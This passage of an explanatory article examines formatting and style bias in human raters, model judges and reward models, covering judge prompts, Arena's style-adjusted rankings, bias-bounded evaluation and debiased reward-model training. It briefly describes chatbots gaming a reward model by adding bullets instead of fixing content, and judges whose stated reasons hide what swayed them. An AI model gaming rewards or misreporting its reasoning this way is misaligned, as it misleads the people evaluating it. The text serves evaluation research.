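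If a mild instruction doesn't remove the preference, a team may be tempted to make it stricter. Zhao and colleagues tested five increasingly strict prompts, the closest thing to a test of overcorrection in model judges. Besides the pairs with the same content, they used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations omitted a necessary piece of supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

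The strictest prompt told the judge to call a tie whenever two correct answers differed only in presentation or in the detail of their support. The judges never chose the weaker answer for its citations, but they also largely stopped choosing the better one. GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in 2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 100 per cent under the mildest prompt, and called nearly all the rest ties. This is unsurprising, because the strictest prompt told it to ignore what made that answer better.

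A less strict prompt is more worrying because it looks sensible. It told the judge to consider correctness first, then use the completeness of the support to separate equally correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie in 28.5 per cent of comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21 per cent. The judges had become less able to tell a good answer from a slightly better one, but they had not started penalizing citations.

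The wording one step milder may be the best compromise. With it, judges had to choose the better answer overall and ignore citations, length and polish unless these changed the answer's correctness or added necessary information. On pairs that people also found nearly equal, the three commercial judges called a tie at least 96 per cent of the time. On a second set of 50 pairs based on financial questions, in which one answer was really better, they still chose that answer in at least 88 per cent of comparisons.

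Suppose both descaling answers give the right steps in the right order, but only the plain one says how much descaler to use. A judge told to ignore everything except correctness may call a tie. The judge would still get an excellent bias score on matched pairs and do just as well on glaring errors. Only pairs with a small difference in quality would show that the instruction had made the judge less sensitive to such differences.

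Zhao and colleagues restored much of this ability by having the model reduce both answers to plain records of their content before comparing them. The judges chose the better answer at least 96.5 per cent of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single call. They also had the model note any missing support in the first step, so part of the judging was done before the comparison.

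Training can overcorrect a judge more than a prompt can. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined several recent reward models whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for long answers. These models penalised length, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one. A team that trains its judge on examples of badly formatted correct answers should watch for the same overcorrection.

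### What a judge's explanation is worth

Reading a judge's reasons may not reveal its bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as new or old, or as the work of an expert, a person or a language model. The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges never mentioned them in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended this to more models and found that some open-weight ones occasionally mentioned the labels. The commercial models did so less often but were no less biased.

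A judge may also present the irrelevant feature as a merit. When the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred the version with citations, their reasons nearly always used words such as "source" or "citation", often to praise the answer as better supported. A judge that prefers the bulleted descaling answer could call it "clearer and more thorough". The team can't tell from that explanation whether the judge compared steps or layouts, but it can find out by giving the judge a matched pair.

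This is also a reason to be careful with self-critique. If the first explanation leaves out the influence of formatting, a second one may leave it out too. It seems safer to ask the critic what differs between the answers than to ask whether the judge was biased.

### Two prompts to test

The following untested warning would go before the answers. It borrows the milder wording from Zhao and colleagues and adapts it to formatting.

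> Decide which answer gives the user more accurate and complete instructions. Headings, bullets and bold text are not evidence that an answer is right or wrong, so do not prefer an answer for having or lacking them. Prefer an answer that is more accurate or contains necessary information the other leaves out, even if the difference is small. Call a tie only if you find no such difference.

The third sentence is there to stop the judge from calling everything a tie. If the ratings are for usefulness, the prompt should also include the team's rule on how much credit layout deserves.

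For self-critique, the judge would first give a verdict in the ordinary way. The team would then send the question, both answers and the verdict with this instruction:

> List every difference in what the two answers tell the user to do or believe. Leave out differences in layout. For each difference, say which answer is right and why. Then say whether these differences support the verdict.

A final call would give the judge this list and ask it to decide again:

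> Choose the answer that the listed differences favour, whether or not it matches the earlier verdict. If the list contains no difference that matters, call a tie.

Neither instruction mentions motives because of Claude's mistake on the Wakefield question. The prompt doesn't need to say whose verdict it was, since Yin and colleagues found that attributing the verdict to another model changed Claude's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Self-critique takes three calls instead of one, so a team with many answers to rate could try the warning first and use self-critique only if the warning fails.

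Testing a prompt is easier with a model judge than with people. If every comparison is a separate call, the judge can't remember a pair, so the team can use the same pairs with the old prompt and the new one. It scores each verdict as 1, −1 or 0, as for the bias score, and subtracts the new number from the old. The average difference *D* is the drop in the bias score. If *q* is the average of the squared differences, the standard error for *n* pairs is

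SE = √((q − D²)/n)

Suppose that with a new prompt, 40 of 200 verdicts change from the formatted version to a tie, 8 change from a tie to the formatted version, and the rest stay the same. The drop is 32/200, or 0.16, as large as the drop that step-by-step reasoning produced in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here *q* is 48/200, so the standard error is 0.03 and the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.22. With two separate samples of this size and few ties, the interval for a drop from 0.76 to 0.60 would be about twice as wide.

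The team should also run both prompts on pairs that differ slightly in quality. The better answer should be the formatted one in half the pairs and the plain one in the other half. If the new prompt helps when the better answer is plain but hurts when it is formatted, the judge has started to penalize formatting. For self-critique, the team also needs a comparison in which the judge reconsiders its verdict without the list of differences. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from reconsidering the verdict.

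The result holds only for the model the team tested. As Soumik points out, a provider can change a model but keep its name, so the team should keep its test pairs and rerun them from time to time.

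## Removing formatting or adjusting the scores

A note, a warning or a prompt works only if the rater or model judge acts on it. A team can instead change what raters see, or correct the scores afterwards, so nobody has to notice their own bias or guess its size. But the team has to decide which formatting is irrelevant, and a mistake in that decision affects every score.

### One format for every answer

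The most direct correction is to show all answers in the same format. Soumik recommends this for comparing chatbots, although he didn't include it among the nine strategies he tested. It hardly needs an experiment for layout alone, because if both descaling answers are shown as plain paragraphs, their layout gives the rater no reason to prefer either.

Real answers also differ in wording, and a conversion can leave traces of the old layout. "Empty tank. Add descaler. Run cycle." is fine as a list but choppy as a paragraph, so raters may come to favour answers that were plain to begin with. A language model can turn the fragments into proper sentences, but it may also correct the misplaced rinse, or misplace one that was right, so someone should compare a sample of the conversions with the originals. The team can also convert both versions in each matched pair and measure the bias score again.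 If raters still prefer one version, the conversion has left traces of the original layout.

The shared format could equally be a bulleted list, since the comparison only requires the same layout. Neither format removes differences in length.

Some formatting carries content. Suppose an answer gives the dose of descaler in a table.

| Tank | Soft water | Hard water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 60 ml | 90 ml |
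| 2 litres | 120 ml | 180 ml |

A script that deletes a table's markup leaves "Tank Soft water Hard water 1 litre 60 ml 90 ml 2 litres 120 ml 180 ml", and the rater has to guess which dose goes with which water. A faithful plain version needs full sentences, such as "For a 1-litre tank, use 60 ml with soft water and 90 ml with hard water." That works for two rows, but forty rows written this way would be very hard to read.

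Code is less forgiving. In the programming language Python, indentation determines which commands depend on a condition.

```
if tank_is_empty:
    fill_tank()
start_pump()
```

Here the pump starts whether or not the tank was empty. If a converter indents the last line too, the pump starts only when the tank was empty. If it removes all the indentation, the program won't run.

The team should therefore leave code blocks and larger tables alone and remove only the headings, bold text and bullets around them. It should also keep the numbers in a list if the answer later refers to a step by number. Raters may still favor an answer just because it contains a table. Soumik did not measure the effect of tables or code blocks separately, so the team should test them with separate matched pairs, such as a small table of doses and the same doses written in sentences.

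### Separate ratings for correctness and usefulness

Users care about formatting, but a chatbot trained only on ratings of plain text gets no reward for presenting the descaling steps as a convenient list. A team can solve this by having raters judge correctness on the plain text and usefulness on the version that users will see.

Raters must rate correctness before they see the layout, and they should not be able to change that rating afterwards. Having different people rate correctness and usefulness is safer still. A rater who finds a bulleted answer clear may assume it is correct and call it useful for that reason, which can bring the bias back into the usefulness rating. Showing the correctness rating beside the answer would spare the rater from guessing, but an error in it would then affect both ratings.

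If the team has decided that layout must never make up for a factual error, it can rank answers by correctness and use usefulness ratings only to break ties. It then needs usefulness ratings only for answers that pass the correctness check. If each rating costs £1 and 600 of 1,000 answers pass, the total cost is £1,600 instead of £2,000.

### Style terms in a ranking

If the votes are already in, or the team wants people to see answers as they normally appear, the team can estimate how much style affected the votes and subtract that effect. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. One reason for this choice, according to Arena's *FAQ*,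 is that the model is easy to extend with other features, including style.

With a style term, the model is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the effect of one unit of style difference on the log-odds. If chatbot A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If γ is 0.25 and A's answers are one unit ahead in style, style accounts for 0.25 of the 0.405. Subtracting it leaves adjusted log-odds of 0.155, which is a win rate of 54 per cent.

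Dubois and colleagues made a similar correction slightly earlier, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They adjusted the win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares chatbots' answers, for differences in length. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the differences and applied the function tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. An answer six standard deviations longer than its rival therefore counts as barely longer than one that is three standard deviations longer.

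In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, extended the idea to markup. It counted each answer's tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes), headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by their total, then put the results on a common scale. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

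Length mattered far more than markup. With all four features in the model, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two chatbots are equally strong, one extra unit of length raises the win rate from 50 to 56 per cent, while one extra unit of all three kinds of markup together raises it only to about 52 per cent. This suggests the voters had only a mild preference for markup, like the two people in Soumik's study and unlike most of his model judges. The comparison is rough, since an answer full of markup and a plain one may be more than one unit apart.

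The adjustment still changed the ranking in 2024. The table gives the overall ranks of five chatbots, all long since superseded, before and after LMSYS adjusted for different features.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length only | Markup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
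| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell behind most of the leading models, and Claude 3 Opus rose six places. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 rose substantially, but with both adjustments it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard questions.

The markup-only column overstates the effect of markup. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists, so the list coefficient included part of the effect of length. A team that adjusts for bullets but not for length can overestimate the effect of bullets in the same way.

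Arena still uses style terms in some of its rankings. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has left them out by default since August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases it had found in votes from a new kind of comparison: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

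An adjustment covers only the style features that someone has thought to include, and that list has grown. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone, because they suspected these might influence voters as much as layout does.

### When style and quality go together

The main objection to style terms is that better answers often differ in style too. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it better. If voters reward such answers for their reasoning, the statistical model attributes the preference to length, and the adjustment removes credit for real quality. Arena acknowledges the same problem with its adjustment for tone, since positive answers may also be better.

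Suppose the true effect of style on voters is 0.10 per unit, and that each extra unit of style comes with better content that adds another 0.15. The model can estimate only the total, so its γ is 0.25. In the earlier example, adjusting by this estimate lowers chatbot A's win rate from 60 to 54 per cent. The correct adjustment would subtract only 0.10, because the other 0.15, three-fifths of the total, reflects better content. That would leave log-odds of 0.305 and a win rate of 58 per cent.

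More votes would not solve this. They would only make the estimate of 0.25 more precise.

If a small team compares just two chatbots, and one always uses bullets while the other never does, it also can't separate strength from style using the votes. A strength difference of 0.405 with no style effect fits the votes as well as a strength difference of 0.155 with a style effect of 0.25. Separating the two requires chatbots that vary their layout, or evidence from elsewhere.

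Matched pairs provide that evidence. Both versions have the same content, so the difference in strength is zero and the votes measure the effect of layout alone. In the invented example from the start, raters chose the formatted version 128 times and the plain one 52 times. Without the ties, the effect of layout is ln(128/52), or 0.90 in log-odds, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.58 to 1.22.

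Suppose these raters compare a chatbot that uses bullets with one that doesn't, and the first wins 75 per cent of the time. Subtracting the layout effect of 0.90 lowers its win rate to 55 per cent, but uncertainty about that effect alone means the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 47 to 63 per cent. Two hundred matched pairs are therefore enough to show that layout explains most of the lead, but not to show which chatbot is better.

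That calculation applies to ratings of correctness. If the ratings are for usefulness and the team thinks the formatted version deserves to win 55 per cent of matched pairs, the team should leave in ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and subtract only 0.70.

Like a fixed deduction, a single style coefficient may be right only on average. Arena's exception for search suggests that this is a problem in practice. The team can estimate separate coefficients for different kinds of answer, but each one needs its own data.

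A style term also cannot fix an individual verdict. If a rater approved the faulty descaling answer because of its bullets, the adjustment lowers the overall score of the chatbot that used them, but the record still lists the answer as correct. This may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but not for deciding which answers to publish.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

A team can also limit how much formatting can change a score without estimating the direction of the change. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) developed such a method for model judges in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*. It draws on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published statistics to protect the people whose data they include.

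The judge first scores a batch of answers. The team then makes copies of the batch, each with one answer reformatted or reworded without changing its content, and has the judge score them again. The sensitivity Δ is the root-mean-square distance between each new set of scores and the original set. The team also chooses τ, the largest change in the scores it will tolerate, and δ, the acceptable probability of a larger change.

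The method guarantees the limit if

α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ

where α is a shrinkage factor. If α is 0.5, every score moves halfway towards a fixed central value. Finally, the method adds a small amount of random noise.

Suppose reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.2 points, and the team wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of a movement of more than 0.5 points. The square root is about 14, so α must be below 0.18. Two answers that were one point apart end up less than 0.18 points apart. The shrinkage is severe because the proof allows for occasional movements much larger than the typical one.

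Feuer and colleagues present the noise as the part that reduces the bias, but their proof sets only an upper limit on the noise, and less is always acceptable. In this example, with 500 answers and α at 0.15, the limit is about 0.002 points, so the shrinkage is what reduces the bias.

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the scores. If the judge gives the bulleted descaling answer 8 and the plain one 7, the bulleted answer still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The method limits the bias in points, but it shrinks real differences in quality by the same factor. It is most useful as a warning against reading much into small gaps, and a team could get much of that benefit by reporting the sensitivity next to the scores.

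Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. For formatting and one other source of bias, the new scores correlated 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings, mostly above 80 per cent. For formatting with one judge, QwQ-32B, the paper gives both 88 and 81 per cent. It also gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, which makes the results hard to interpret.

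Even a clear result of this kind would not show that the scores had become more accurate. The original rankings contain the bias, so a method that changed nothing would correlate perfectly with them. A better test would compare the new scores with human judgments of correctness on answers whose layout and quality vary independently.

The guarantee is also limited to one batch of answers and to the kinds of reformatting that the team tried, along with any others that move the scores no more than those do. It assumes that the team knows the true sensitivity, which the team may underestimate if it uses only a few copies. Because each copy changes only one answer, the guarantee doesn't cover a chatbot that puts bullets in all 500 answers.

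### Training reward models to ignore layout

Formatting bias does the most damage in a reward model, because developers train a chatbot to get high scores from it. A reward model usually learns from preferences with the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, except that each answer has its own score. If its training data include the 128 choices for formatted versions and 52 for plain ones, the best fit scores the formatted version 0.90 higher. The chatbot can then gain 0.90 by adding bullets to a descaling answer, without fixing the rinse.

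One remedy is to balance the training data. The team takes a pair in which one answer is really better, for instance because it includes the final rinse, and makes a bulleted and a plain version of each answer. The better answer wins in all four combinations. Bullets now appear equally often on winners and losers, so the model can't predict the winner from the layout. Soumik cites work by Park and colleagues (2024) in which debiased training data reduced bias in models trained as evaluators.

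This works only if the original choice was right. If a rater chose the worse answer because of its bullets, the team copies that mistake into four training examples. Having raters compare the answers in plain text avoids this.

The team can also add matched pairs directly and penalise the model for scoring the two halves differently. The penalty is

λ × (score of formatted version − score of plain version)²

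where λ (lambda) sets its strength. Suppose that the rest of the data pull the gap towards 0.90, and that the model sees one matched pair for each biased choice. With λ at 0.1, the gap that minimises the total error is about 0.47, and with λ at 0.5 it is about 0.17. The penalty reduces the bias but doesn't remove it while the biased choices are still in the data.

An option that takes less work is to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a fixed amount from its score for each bullet or heading. This has the same problem as a style term, since some of those bullets may deserve their credit. The penalty is also riskier here because the chatbot adapts to it. If the penalty is too large, the chatbot learns to write everything in paragraphs, and if it covers only bullets, the chatbot may switch to bold text or emojis.

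Changing the training data can also overcorrect, as it did for the reward models that came to penalise long answers. A team trying to reduce formatting bias should check whether its model prefers plain wrong answers to bulleted correct ones, using topics and layouts absent from the training data.

The ordinary bias score can mislead in this test. A reward model almost never gives two versions exactly the same score, so it may score the formatted one slightly higher in every pair and get a bias score of 1. The team should also report the average score gap on matched pairs as a share of the average gap between good and bad answers. If bullets add 0.02 to the score, that matters little when including the final rinse adds 2, but a great deal when it adds 0.05.

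### Costs, data and assumptions

The four corrections suit different stages of the work.

| Correction | Main cost | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One format for all answers | Converting the answers and checking a sample, plus a second rating if usefulness matters | Matched pairs to test the converter | The removed layout carries no content |
| Style terms | Very little once the votes are in | Many votes on chatbots that vary their style, or matched pairs | Style differences don't come with unmeasured differences in quality |
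| Bias-bounded evaluation | Extra calls to the model judge | Reformatted copies of the answers, but no human ratings | The copies include changes at least as influential as those in real use |
| Reward-model training | Training and testing a new model | Many pairs in both layouts, with reliable choices | What the model learns carries over to new topics and layouts |

Style terms take little work to add, partly because Arena has released the code behind its rankings for anyone to use. The package from LMArena, Arena's former name, includes a worked example with style terms.

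A team that uses more than one of these corrections should avoid correcting the same bias twice. Suppose raters judge correctness on plain text, and an analyst then subtracts the 0.90 the team measured when raters could see the bullets. Two equally good chatbots should each win half of their comparisons, but the one that normally uses bullets would have an adjusted win rate of 29 per cent. The analyst should measure the bias that remains under the conditions in which raters gave the scores, and subtract only that.
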